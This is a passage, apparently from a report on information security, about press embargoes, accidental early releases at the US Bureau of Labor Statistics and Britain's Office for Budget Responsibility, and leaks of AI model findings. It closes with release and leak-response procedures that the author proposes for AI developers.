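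Other outlets break embargoes on purpose. In 2008 the technology site TechCrunch complained about public relations firms and announced, "From this point on we will break every embargo we agree to." Columbia Journalism Review, which quotes the announcement, also describes an embargo that reporters might have been tempted to break, because the journal's subscribers could read its papers for two weeks before reporters were allowed to write about them. Oransky objected but kept to the embargo.

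Mistakes cause breaches too. EurekAlert! uses US Eastern time and warns press officers to take care when British and American clocks change on different dates. Automatic publishing is another risk. On May 22, 2025, *Time* magazine posted an embargoed story about Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and then removed it (Roush, 2025, *Time magazine publishes embargoed tech article*). The quick removal suggests, but doesn't prove, a scheduling error. It achieved little, because a full copy had apparently reached the news app NewsBreak, and VentureBeat reproduced it.

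A leak can also start with an insider. On June 19, 2000, the website NASA Watch reported details of a classified NASA briefing to the White House about signs of water on Mars. *Science* was due to publish the research just over a week later. Within two days the BBC and *USA Today* had the story on their homepages, according to Physics World. *Science* and NASA considered the embargo broken, but the details had come from a government briefing that the journal's agreement with reporters did not cover. An AI developer that briefs both officials and reporters about a finding runs the same risk.

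### Sanctions

The usual punishment is loss of early access, but penalties vary. In 2016 the website Motherboard and its parent company, Vice, lost access to embargoed material on EurekAlert! for six weeks after Motherboard published a story on a *Science* paper before the embargo lifted. The National Association of Science Writers (NASW, 2016) quotes an AAAS official who welcomed Motherboard's apology but said its reporters had been involved in an earlier violation. When Reuters broke an embargo on two heart studies, the American College of Cardiology barred Reuters reporters from its next annual meeting, though Reuters called the breach inadvertent. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published both papers, imposed no penalty.

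It is hard to tell how well these punishments deter anyone. Oransky reported in *WHO media sanctions have little effect* that other outlets broke a World Health Organization (WHO) embargo on a story about children's medicines within about a week of the WHO punishing *The New York Times* for a breach. One episode can't settle the question, because nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without the punishment. Embargo Watch collects cases of breaches, but calculating a breach rate would also require a count of the embargoes that reporters kept.

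When someone breaks an embargo, the source usually lifts it for everyone. The WHO did so at 4:28 a.m. that day, and Oransky (2020) reproduces a notice in which *Science* did the same for a study of Arctic dogs. In October 2023 the European Society for Medical Oncology found that some late-breaking abstracts, which summarize the newest trial results, had appeared online early. It immediately released all the late-breaking abstracts but kept the full data under embargo until the talks at its meeting (ESMO, 2023). Lifting an embargo restores equal access, but reporters who honored it lose the extra time they had to check their stories.

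### Cancer abstracts and share prices

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) holds a large annual meeting where researchers present trials of new cancer drugs. For years it sent members a book of abstracts about two weeks beforehand to help them plan which sessions to attend, with a warning not to trade on the contents. In January 2003, The Cancer Letter's *ASCO Ends Early Distribution Of Abstracts To Halt “ASCO Effect” On Stock Market* (2003) announced the end of the practice, but in 2007 members were still getting the book before the meeting.

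ASCO's abstract book went to 24,000 physicians that year. Within days, shares in ImClone Systems fell by more than 9%, Regeneron fell by almost 15% and Onyx rose by almost 10%. Patient Care's *ASCO Abstract Book May Covertly Reach Wall Street Insiders* relays these figures from *The Wall Street Journal*, which also found investors who admitted trading on the abstracts. Some argued that the embargo did not bind them because they had received the data from third parties. ASCO replied that it served doctors and patients, "not Wall Street", and that anyone who breached its confidentiality rules risked prosecution.

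Sending a book to 24,000 people for 14 days adds up to 336,000 person-days of exposure. At the made-up leak rate used earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 99.9%. An investment analyst made the same point in *Mass of cancer research put online* (Babin, 2008), saying that it is hard to control 25,000 people "with just a piece of paper".

In 2008, ASCO changed its policy and released almost 5,000 abstracts to everyone at 9 p.m. on May 15, about two weeks before the meeting. OncLive's *ASCO Policy Change Creates Massive Avalanche of Pre-Meeting Data* (2008) judged that share prices that year depended more on the research and less on rumors, though it offered no measurements. Kevin Schulman, a professor at Duke University, told Babin that the abstracts contained only partial results and would encourage speculation. He wanted ASCO to release the studies only to people at the meeting.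 That would have kept incomplete results from the public but given attendees an advantage over everyone else.

Researchers have also checked share prices for signs that trial results leaked before companies announced them. *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000) examined 98 products in Phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval. Between 120 and 3 trading days before the announcement, shares linked to successful products rose by 27% on average, while those linked to failures fell by 4%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The study calls this indirect evidence that insider trading may be common. But the period covers almost half a year, and investors can also make good guesses from earlier trials and other public news.

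A much larger study, *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022), found no such sign just before the news. It covered 13,807 trials from 2000 to 2020 and compared each company's share price movement with an estimate of its normal movement, given the wider market. On the day before the news, the difference was not statistically significant. On the day of the news, shares fell by an average of about 2% more than expected when a trial missed its main goal. Both studies can be right, because insider buying a month ahead would not show up in the price change on the last day.

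Averages can also hide individual cases of insider trading. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* found no detectable insider trading at large drug companies, but noted that US regulators had charged or sued nearly 100 people since 2007 in cases involving non-public results on drugs and devices. In *Profiting from insider clinical data*, Oransky reports that *The Seattle Times* found at least 26 cases of doctors leaking details of ongoing drug research to Wall Street firms. Those doctors were working on the research, so a stricter embargo on reporters would not have stopped them. Because insiders can leak too, the price studies cannot show how much information leaked through embargoed papers and how much came from company staff or investigators.

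ASCO now bars authors, sponsors and journalists from publicising an abstract or trading on it before its release. This rule is clearer than the warning ASCO used to print in its book of abstracts, but ASCO's decision to stop mailing the book was more important.

### Whom embargoes serve

Critics doubt that embargoes are good for readers. Vincent Kiernan argues that they make science writers lazy. Reporters who receive the same papers and press releases at the same time, with the same deadline, have less reason to look for their own stories, and their coverage is likely to be similar. George Lundberg, a former editor-in-chief of the medical journal *JAMA*, said the system "was always mostly about preserving a journal's image and a publisher's brand" (reposted in Awesome Capital, 2024). In the same article, Oransky objected to the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s decision to limit embargoed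 access and said that journals should give early access to all media or to none.

Oransky's broader complaint, which NASW (2013) summarises, is that journalists let "powerful institutions dictate terms of coverage in exchange for early access". An institution that can withdraw access may discourage criticism without making a threat. The danger is greater when one company controls access to the story. A reporter who loses access to one journal can still cover the others, but only OpenAI can offer an early look at its next model.

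Defenders reply that reporters write better stories when they are not racing each other. EurekAlert! says embargoes give them time to produce accurate and nuanced coverage. ScienceBlog calls Kiernan's charge of laziness "specious", because most news, apart from sport and disasters, depends on reporters getting technical information early and having time to digest it. The defence is plausible for a difficult paper, though neither source supports it with a count of errors. It is much weaker for a simple announcement, such as a company releasing a model, which a reporter doesn't need four days to understand.

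### Embargoes at AI launches

AI developers combine press briefings with embargoes and contracts. *Time* accidentally published its story on Claude 4 Opus early, which is how readers learned of a safety finding. The story was mainly about the model's risks and the measures against them, so it confirms that Anthropic has used an embargo for safety information.

OpenAI showed GPT-5 to five software developers a couple of weeks before its launch in August 2025. Willison (2025), one of the five, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a legal contract and so a stronger restraint than a reporter's promise. OpenAI also held a press briefing, which *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted on launch day. But GitHub, which hosts software projects, accidentally published details of GPT-5 and its four variants before the launch, according to Android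 Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5 leaks, hinting at better math and coding abilities* (2025). AI developers can also leak their own announcements. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "human error" had exposed a draft about Mythos in March 2026.

A briefing also lets the company influence what reporters write about. At OpenAI's September 2026 briefing on GPT-6 Astra, company president Greg Brockman discussed whether the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is a more attractive subject for OpenAI than the finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If a developer wants an embargo to improve accuracy, it should send reporters the full system card and let them show it to independent experts who accept the same terms.

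### What a promise can protect

Someone who thinks only of their own interests will break an embargo when

G > p × L

where G is what they gain by breaking it, p is the chance that the source identifies them, and L is what they would lose in future access. A science reporter gains a few hours' lead on one paper and could lose early access to a new batch every week, so the promise usually holds. For an investor who gets an abstract from a friendly doctor, L is zero. The threat works less well for an AI developer's occasional guests than for reporters who cover the company all year.

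An embargo is therefore a poor way to protect a headline result that could move a market. A trader could have made far more money from the cryptography findings of December 2026 than any reporter's access is worth. The threat of sanctions also doesn't prevent accidental releases by an honest recipient's colleagues, editors or publishing software.

Before sending anything out under embargo, a developer can ask whether it could publish the same material to everyone within minutes of a breach. ESMO could do this because its abstracts were finished and harmless to publish. A system card passes this test if the developer has already announced the headline result and removed the information hazards. Most benchmark scores and alignment results also pass. A working jailbreak, an unfixed software flaw or an attack method fails, so reporters should not get it early.

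An embargo of one or two days is probably enough for material that passes. The terms should forbid trading as well as early publication, and give the release time in a named time zone. The developer should have the final card ready to publish before it sends the first copy, because someone could break the embargo within the hour.

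## Publishing to everyone at the same moment

Even a developer that has kept a finding secret for weeks can publish it early by mistake. Several of the early releases already described involved no dishonesty, including the unemployment figures that Labor Department staff posted a day early in 2012 and the GPT-5 details that GitHub put online in 2025. These mistakes are easier to document than theft, because posting a file on a public website leaves records that whispering a number doesn't, so the known cases can't show which is more common. They do show in detail how a release goes wrong, especially the cases at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility.

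### Three failures in seven months

Between January and August 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave some people inflation files, a jobs estimate and technical explanations before everyone else. The bureau's own reviews found no dishonest motive. The acting Labor Secretary then appointed a team of government and outside experts. Their *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision* (Swirsky, Arora and colleagues, 2024) attributed all three failures to human error. In a June 2026 audit, *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information*, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General put more of the blame on software, testing and management.

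The inflation files came out early on May 15. The bureau was due to publish the Consumer Price Index, its main measure of inflation, at 8:30 a.m. At 8:00 a contractor was supposed to start the software that copies finished files to the public server. A safeguard, due to take effect at the same time, would stop an automatic task from copying the inflation tables until 8:33. The contractor started the software at 7:58, before the safeguard was on, and the tables were on the website a minute later.

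A firewall should still have stopped them, and it did block the route the bureau had chosen for the files. But in March the bureau had finished installing new copying software, which automatically looked for another route if the first was blocked, a feature the bureau did not know about. The old software could use only one route at a time, so the same firewall rules had been enough. Testers had checked that the new software worked when staff followed the procedure, but had not tried breaking the procedure.

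Users of 72 internet service providers reached the files before 8:30. The number of people is unknown because one provider can serve many customers. The auditors thought early readers could have gained a trading advantage but did not identify any trades.

According to the auditors, the bureau took twenty minutes to notice the early release, although Swirsky and colleagues wrote that it noticed "immediately". An IT specialist found the files at 8:19. The specialist's supervisor began investigating without alerting the bureau's breach-reporting address, and the commissioner did not hear about the problem until about 8:55, after the official release.

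The bureau has since prevented the software from starting before 8:00 and from copying anything to the public server before 8:30, and has limited transfers to a single route. Federal employees now do the contractor's job, a weaker remedy because an employee could also start the software two minutes early. Swirsky and colleagues recommended switching on the automatic block at 7:30 or earlier, so that a small mistake at 8:00 would do no harm. They also noticed that the staff who started the copying apparently worked from an emailed instruction and did not join the call where their colleagues managed the release.

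On August 21 the bureau had the opposite problem and published a preliminary revision of its job counts late. The revision was due at 10:00 a.m. but appeared at 10:34 by the auditors' account and 10:32 by the experts'. Staff had inserted the announcement by hand into another news release, so the file still carried the previous day's timestamp, and a safeguard rejected files that nobody had modified within 90 minutes of the release. When staff tried to post the web version at 10:03, a second safeguard blocked it until 10:05. The testers had not foreseen any of this because the operations manual left out the special procedure. Swirsky and colleagues traced the delay to the bureau's fixes for the May failure.

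At 10:01 people began asking why the website still showed the previous year's figure. An informal policy let staff discuss a number after its scheduled release time, so supervisors emailed the revision to customer service staff, who gave it to people who called or wrote in. Bloomberg reported at the time that three banks were among the callers.

The bureau had rehearsed a late release the day before. Its crisis plan required staff to inform the commissioner within five minutes, but senior leaders did not get the internal message until 10:47, after they had heard from the Labor Department's director of public affairs. The bureau now publishes the revision through its normal process, and staff must wait for an "all clear" message before they discuss any release with outsiders.

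The remaining failure involved explanations of figures that were already public. On January 31 an employee emailed 19 people at banks, investment firms and trading companies about a change in how the bureau measured used car prices. The email drew on internal material, and the bureau did not publish its own explanation until two weeks later. The employee then emailed 7 people on February 15 and 50 on February 27 about an odd pattern in housing costs. These emails included notes that colleagues had never meant for the public, and part of the explanation was wrong. The employee called the recipients "super users", though the bureau said it had no such category.

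The employee seems to have been trying to help. The bureau valued full and fast answers but had no written procedure for complicated questions. A supervisor received copies of all the emails but saw no drafts. A senior colleague noticed the error on February 27, and the employee retracted that day's email an hour and a half after sending it. Meanwhile, an associate commissioner learned of it from a post on Twitter.

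The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the emails gave anyone an advantage, but they brought the bureau bad press and questions from Congress. Supervisors now check draft replies to complex questions. Swirsky and colleagues suggested that the bureau go further and copy the Federal Reserve, which answers only simple questions directly. The bureau would post its answers to substantive questions on a public page. An AI developer could easily adopt this rule. After a system card comes out, an investor may ask whether a surprising score came from a faulty test, and the answer could be as valuable to that investor as the score.

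### Britain's budget forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, publishes its forecast when the finance minister finishes presenting the budget to Parliament. The document reveals the main tax changes, so it has to stay secret until then. On November 26, 2025, anyone who knew the web address could download it about two hours early.

The OBR's website ran on WordPress, a common publishing system, with an add-on called Download Monitor. The add-on normally controls access to files and can block requests before a set time, but it makes readers download a PDF instead of opening it in their browser. To avoid this, somebody had turned on an option that sends readers straight to the file. That option also exposed the file's real address and left the folder open to everyone. The address was easy to predict because it followed the pattern of earlier forecasts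 with a new month and year, according to BBC News.

Between 11:30 and 11:35 a.m., a web developer uploaded the forecast to what everyone involved believed was a private draft area. Logs analysed in the NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) show 534 failed requests for the forecast's web address, starting at 3:22 the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 probably came from automated software that tried about once a minute for hours at a time. The first full download, at 11:35:17, came from one of the internet addresses this software had used.

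Reuters published an alert about the tax rises at 11:41, when only 13 downloads had succeeded. A journalist from another organisation told the OBR two minutes later. So many people were using the site that staff struggled to remove the file, and they did not manage to rename it until 12:07. The file remained on Cloudflare, which the OBR's hosting company used to store copies of web pages around the world so that a busy site can keep up with demand. The OBR was not Cloudflare's direct customer, and its attempts to clear the copies through the hosting company did not work immediately. The finance minister began speaking at 12:34 and had to open with the leak.

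An inquiry led by Baroness Sarah Hogg and Dame Susan Rice found no sign of a hostile attack or of help from inside the OBR. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the failure had "inflicted heavy damage on the OBR’s reputation". The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, took "full responsibility" and resigned on December 1, the day the inquiry reported, according to BBC News' *OBR head resigns over Budget day publishing error*.

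The inquiry, which had only five days and incomplete logs, counted 43 early downloads. The NCSC later obtained the caching service's logs and counted at least 24,701. It also found 16 early downloads of the previous forecast, in March 2025. Three of those were link previews generated by WhatsApp, so somebody was probably sharing the link. The NCSC had no logs from before March 2025, so the same fault may have exposed earlier forecasts without anyone noticing, though there is no evidence that it did.

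The NCSC advised the OBR to publish its forecasts on GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has built-in tools for timed releases. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

### Accidental disclosures by AI developers

Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos in March 2026. Its website publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were available without a login to anyone who knew how to request them. Most were leftovers such as logos and banners, but one was a draft announcement of the new model.

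That draft contained the headline result, a claim that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). It also described Anthropic's plan to give the model to defenders first, so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar. Attackers could now read about that plan while only a small group of early customers was testing the model.

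Anthropic closed the store after Fortune, the magazine that broke the story, told the company about it. The company blamed human error in configuring the store, said its AI tools were not involved, and described the files as early drafts. The Mythos draft was evidently well advanced, since it already had web headings and a publication date.

Fortune published its stories late on Thursday evening, March 26, after the US stock market had closed. The next day, an investment fund that holds cybersecurity companies fell 4.5%, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell about 6% (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*). PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* relays a Bloomberg report that attributed the fall to the leak. The timing fits, but we can't tell from one day's prices how much of the fall had other causes. Investors were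 already nervous because these shares had also dropped in February, after Anthropic announced a tool that scans software for flaws.

Anyone who had found the draft before Fortune did could have bet against those shares. Nolan does not report how long the store had been open. Two security researchers found the documents separately, so finding them did not take unusual luck. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make it much easier to search for files exposed this way.

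When the same finding affects several developers, one of them can also spoil a careful release by the others. In late July 2026, Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies disclosed this separately, with Google last. After the first disclosure, anyone who knew that Irregular also tested models for the other companies had reason to suspect that those companies were affected too. A contractor that finds the same problem at several companies should propose a single release time for all of them.

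### A release procedure

An AI developer should assume that somebody is already requesting the system card once a minute. Until the release time, the server that holds the card must refuse every request for it, at any address. A "draft" label does not block requests, as the OBR discovered. The safest arrangement is to keep the card on an internal system and copy it to the public server at the release time. The NCSC thought building and maintaining such a system would be too great a burden for the OBR, which has no IT department, but an AI developer has plenty of engineers who could do it.

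Copying the files at the last moment does make a late release more likely. Swirsky and colleagues wanted the Bureau of Labor Statistics to put its files in place at least an hour ahead, so that staff had time to fix problems. A developer can do this without letting anyone read the card early by putting an encrypted copy on its public servers an hour ahead and sending them the key at the release time. The key is only a few dozen characters, so it is quick to send. If encryption is too complicated, the developer should accept the risk of being late, because people forgive a ten-minute delay and an early card cannot be taken back once thousands of people have copied it.

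An unguessable address is a useful extra barrier. If it ends in 20 random letters and digits, there are 36²⁰ possibilities (about 1.3 × 10³¹), and a program trying a million per second would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ years, on average, to find the right one. But a colleague can still paste the address into a chat, as somebody apparently did with Britain's March forecast, so it should never be the only protection.

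Two people should approve the release. One prepares it, and the other checks the files, the release time and the time zone before either can start the process. This would probably have caught the contractor who started at 7:58. It would not have helped the OBR or Anthropic, because a second person would also have believed the drafts were private. The developer therefore also needs a computer outside its network that keeps requesting the card before release and raises an alarm if a request succeeds. At the OBR, such an alarm could have gone off at about 11:36, five minutes before the Reuters alert. The NCSC recommended this kind of monitoring.

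The rehearsal should include deliberate mistakes. With a dummy card, staff can start too early, give a file the wrong timestamp, or close the usual route between servers. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever the publishing software changes, since both of the bureau's timing failures followed such changes. They also need to practise telling senior people about problems quickly. The bureau's staff failed to alert senior people quickly one day after a tabletop exercise.

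The website must handle the surge of requests at release. Requests for the British forecast peaked at 7,173 in one minute, or about 120 a second, although the OBR had arranged extra capacity that morning. A caching service can handle this load, but the developer should contract with it directly so that staff can delete stored copies and read the logs. Staff also need a way into the publishing system that still works when the public site is overloaded.

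Finally, everyone should get the card from the same place at the same time. An AI launch usually involves a blog post, technical documentation and pages on resellers' websites, and any of these can reveal the result early. The developer should publish the card first, then tell its staff and partners that they can post their own pages. Partners who need text in advance can prepare it with the results left blank.

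| When | What the developer does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A week before, and after any software change | Rehearses with a dummy card and deliberate mistakes | The copying software that got round the bureau's firewall |
| From upload to release | Blocks all access and tests the block from outside | The open draft areas at the OBR and Anthropic |
| One hour before | Opens a call with everyone involved, and two people approve the files and the time | The contractor's early start |
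| Release time | Unlocks the card and checks from outside that readers can open it | The missing jobs revision |
| After that check | Sends the all-clear to staff and partners | Early posts by partners such as GitHub |
| If the card is late | Posts a public notice within five minutes | Answers to individual callers |

### When publication is late

The Bureau of Labor Statistics got into trouble in August 2024 because its staff gave callers a figure after its scheduled release time but before it was online. They may have thought it unfair to hold back a figure that was already due. But only people who knew whom to contact could get it early, and a bank is more likely to know that than a small investor. A caller who got through in the first few minutes could have had the figure about half an hour before it appeared online.

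A public notice lets everyone learn at the same time that the card is late. It should include the reason for the delay and when the developer will publish the card or give another update, but no results. Swirsky and colleagues advised the bureau to post such notices on an official website first and to use social media only as a supplement. They also questioned the bureau's backup plan of tweeting highlights of the data, which could give the bureau's Twitter followers a head start. The developer should keep the notice page on a separate system, because the fault that delays the card may also bring down the main website.

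When an AI developer announces that a card is delayed, investors may suspect a last-minute discovery about the model. The developer should therefore say whether the cause is a technical fault or a change to the findings. It must be truthful, or people will not believe its next notice. It should also announce the new release time far enough ahead for people to see it. The crop forecasters gave two days' notice after the September 11 attacks, but an hour is probably enough for a card delayed by a broken server. If people know the release time, they also won't need to reload the page every few seconds, which would slow the site further.

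Staff need a short script for calls that still come in. They can tell every caller that the card is late and that the notice page will give the new time. They should not discuss the contents before the all-clear, even to confirm a number the caller already has. If the card contains urgent advice, such as installing a patch, the developer should put it in the public notice so that nobody has to call for it.

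## Detecting a leak and responding to it

A server records when a file goes online too early, but if somebody tells a trader a number over the phone, the only public trace may be a price that starts moving before the release. Economists have searched years of trading data for such moves and can find signs of leaks that nobody reported. However, this method needs dozens of releases, and an AI developer has only a few.

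### How to measure an early price move

Markets react to the part of a report that people did not expect. Economists therefore first calculate the surprise, which is the published figure minus the median professional forecast. If hiring beats the forecast, and good hiring news usually lifts share prices, the "correct" direction is up. Economists then measure how far the price moved in that direction in the half hour before the release and in the few minutes after it.

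Suppose that a share index rises 0.2% before a good report and 0.3% after it. Then:

early share = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%

This figure means very little for a single report. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard deviation of five-minute moves in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as 0.12%. If successive moves are independent, the standard deviation over half an hour is √6 times as large, or about 0.29%, so an early rise of 0.2% is ordinary noise. But averaging over n reports divides the noise by √n. Over 75 monthly reports it falls to 0.034%, and an average early move of 0.2% would be almost six times that. Researchers can therefore find a pattern across six years of reports without being able to tell whether any particular report was leaked.

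### Early moves before US reports

Kurov and colleagues examined 30 US economic reports from January 2008 to March 2014, using second-by-second prices of stock index and Treasury bond futures. Twenty of the reports moved markets, and for nine of those, prices began to drift in the correct direction about 30 minutes before release. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two such results among 30 reports, so nine is too many to dismiss. On average, the drift made up about 40% of the total price move. The study estimates that informed traders made about $184 million from it over the period.

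The jobs report moved share prices more than any other report but showed almost no drift. A typical surprise in it moved stock futures by 0.435% in total, but by only 0.001% before the release. Drift was more common where security was looser, appearing before five of the seven reports from organisations outside government but only four of the 13 official ones. In the stock market, the report with the largest share of its price move before release, 67%, was a home sales report that a trade association sent to journalists with a request not to pass it on.

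Two business surveys from the Institute for Supply Management do not fit this pattern. The institute gave journalists nothing in advance, yet prices drifted before both surveys were released, and for one of them 62% of the stock market's move came before the release. Reporters cannot have leaked those figures. The institute's staff might have leaked them, or traders might have run their own surveys.

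Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, looked at orders as well as prices. For each period, they subtracted the volume that sellers initiated from the volume that buyers initiated, then divided by the total. A large imbalance before a release, in the direction that matches the news, suggests that somebody knew the news early. Their data covered the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions and the jobs, GDP and inflation reports from September 1997 to June 2013.

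They found lopsided trading during press lockups before surprise decisions by the Federal Reserve, especially between 20 and 10 minutes before the announcement. There was none in the half hour before those lockups began, and none during the lockups for the other reports. Bernile and colleagues put the profits at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million, depending mainly on how much of the trading they counted as informed. (The two studies seem to disagree about GDP, where Kurov and colleagues did find drift, but only in bonds. Bernile and colleagues relied mainly on stock futures.)

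The timing suggests that the information came from the lockup, though Bernile and colleagues could not identify the route. It might have come from journalists or from Federal Reserve insiders who waited for the lockup so that suspicion would fall on the press. Good forecasters might also trade at the last moment, because buying hours ahead risks losing money on unrelated news. But forecasting skill does not easily explain why they would have beaten the market on interest rates and not on jobs.

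### The British test

Comparing different reports is a weak test, because they differ in more than their security. British ministers lost their early access in July 2017, which let researchers compare the same reports before and after the change. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) did this using pound-dollar futures from 2012 to 2019.

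Until the change, officials received the figures 24 hours ahead, and the number who saw GDP early had grown from about 10 in 2006 to around 50. Four Office for National Statistics reports moved the pound. Three of them (retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production) showed drift before release, averaging 42% of the total move. Two private business surveys that officials did not receive early showed no drift.

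After early access ended in July 2017, the drift shrank by about 94% and the reaction at the release time grew by 32%. Prices also took a few seconds longer to adjust, as expected if more of the news was arriving at once. Traders with satellite images or better forecasting models would have kept their advantage, so the change is better evidence of leaks than anything in the US studies.

Kurov and colleagues also checked two rival explanations. The drift did not change significantly after the Brexit referendum in 2016, and the pound's reaction to US reports became weaker after July 2017, not stronger. But they had only 30 releases of each report from after the change and had to pool them to get a result. They describe the evidence as suggestive of leaks. It is not enough to identify who leaked or which figures were leaked.

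### Innocent reasons for an early move

Some traders collect private data. In the US study, a daily index of online shop prices helped to predict surprises in the official inflation figures. Yet market prices did not drift before the inflation report, so either few traders had the index or they did not use it to trade ahead of the report.

Other traders make better use of public information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a predictor that uses only information available before the announcement, and concludes that careful analysis is a plausible cause of drift. The US study tested a version of this idea by counting only forecasters with good records. That improved the predictions for five of the 20 market-moving reports, but only one of those five had shown drift. Skilled use of public forecasts therefore explains little of the drift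 in that study, though it may explain more in other markets.

To tell a leak from a good forecast, investigators need to know who placed the trades. For US futures, only the exchanges and the CFTC have that information.

### Looking for leaks of AI findings

A developer that publishes four major findings a year cannot use the economists' method. Even if each finding moved something as steady as the S&P 500, the noise in an average of four would be about 0.15%, so an early move of 0.2% would hardly stand out. The developer also has no regular consensus forecast from which to calculate a surprise, and without an announced release time, nobody can say when the pre-release period begins.

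Bitcoin's fall in late 2026 shows how misleading the calculation can be. About half of the fall between early November and December 5 came before the US government's warning about cryptography, while people at two AI companies and in government knew about the weaknesses. But interest rate worries were also pushing the price down, and *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a social media rumour that an AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The early fall would therefore look much the same with or without insiders selling. The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging* reports that the price dropped by more than 5.5% within four and a half hours of the warning. This short window gives a cleaner measure, but it measures the reaction to public news and doesn't show whether there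 was a leak.

Prediction markets can help a developer detect a leak, because the price of a bet on a model's release date reflects when traders currently expect the release. The developer can monitor these prices, along with the share prices of companies whose products its model has broken into, and investigate any sudden change on a day when its staff learned relevant information.

Most alarms will still be false. As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of findings leak, and that monitoring raises an alarm for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 findings, 20 would leak and 16 of those would raise an alarm, but so would 98 of the 980 that did not leak. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, would be real. An alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to accuse anyone, though it is a good reason to check the access logs.

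Individually marked copies can narrow the search further. The developer finds, say, ten places in a document where either of two phrasings would do, and gives each recipient a different combination. Ten such choices make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct copies. If someone posts the document or quotes enough of it, the wording shows whose copy it was. The developer should vary only the phrasing, because changing the scores would give its own staff false results. Marks fail when the leaker paraphrases, and they cannot help when the whole secret is a single word, such as "Critical". A match also doesn't prove that the recipient leaked the document, since someone may have stolen their copy.

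A developer that keeps a dated copy of every draft can also tell roughly when a score leaked, if that score was later corrected, by checking which drafts contain the leaked version. In 1905 the cotton trader Louis Van Riper revealed that he had inside information by complaining that the published figure differed from the one he knew.

### A decision tree for the first hours

The developer should name in advance the person who decides what to do, with a deputy for nights and weekends. That person must be able to act without waiting for the chief executive. In May 2024 the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not hear about the early inflation files until after the official release. The questions run in this order:

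1. Could someone use the leaked material to cause harm?
   - Yes: tell the people who can defend against it, then go to question 2.
   - No: go to question 2.
2. Is the headline result out?
   - Yes: publish it to everyone at once.
   - No: go to question 3.
3. Is there a rumour about the result?
   - Yes: give everyone the same answer, and return to question 2 if the rumour becomes specific and correct.
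   - No: record what happened and start the investigation.

The question about harm comes first because it is the most urgent. If a working attack has leaked, the maker of the affected software needs to know immediately. The AI developer has to block a leaked jailbreak itself. Once attackers may have the details, users need a warning the same day, even if the only advice is to switch off a feature. In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, the public is told only when a patch is ready. The warning should not link to or quote the leaked material. The developer can ask websites to remove copies, but it should assume that some will survive.

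A leaked headline result is simpler to handle. Some people already have it, and they keep their advantage until the developer publishes it. The developer should publish the result promptly in the place where it would have published the full card, mark it as provisional if testing is unfinished, and say when the rest will follow. It should not confirm the result to a reporter first, because that would give more people a head start.

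A developer should respond to every rumour with the same sentence, such as "We do not comment on unpublished results, and our next list of evaluations comes out on March 31." If it denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, reporters would soon learn that "no comment" means yes, and could find out almost anything by asking enough questions. Staff should use the same sentence too. Tangermann writes that during the December scare, technology executives contradicted one another about how serious the threat was.

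A denial can still be right if people need it to protect themselves and everyone receives it at the same time. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. People replacing old cryptography needed to know that the replacement was sound. Denying that RSA was affected would have been riskier, because attackers would have concentrated on elliptic curves.

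### Investigation, sanctions and a public account

The first step in the investigation should be to stop any automatic deletion of logs. Whoever leads the investigation should not have had access to the finding. Investigators should check for mistakes before other causes, because a wrongly configured server is quick to find and accounts for many of the known early releases. If there are signs of trading, the developer should contact the regulator early, since its own logs cannot show who was behind a bet.

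Sanctions should depend on whether the person meant to leak and whether they gained from it. Someone who put a file in the wrong folder and reported it within minutes has helped limit the damage, and dismissing them would discourage others from reporting their own mistakes. Someone who sold a result should lose their job and be referred to the authorities. In either case, the employee should get the allegation in writing and a chance to answer it.

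Within about a month, the developer should publish an account of what leaked, how long it was exposed, how many people had access, whether anyone could have traded on it, and what has changed. The account should say which figures are provisional, because early counts can be badly wrong. The first inquiry into Britain's budget leak, for example, missed almost all of the early downloads.

### Leaking and whistleblowing

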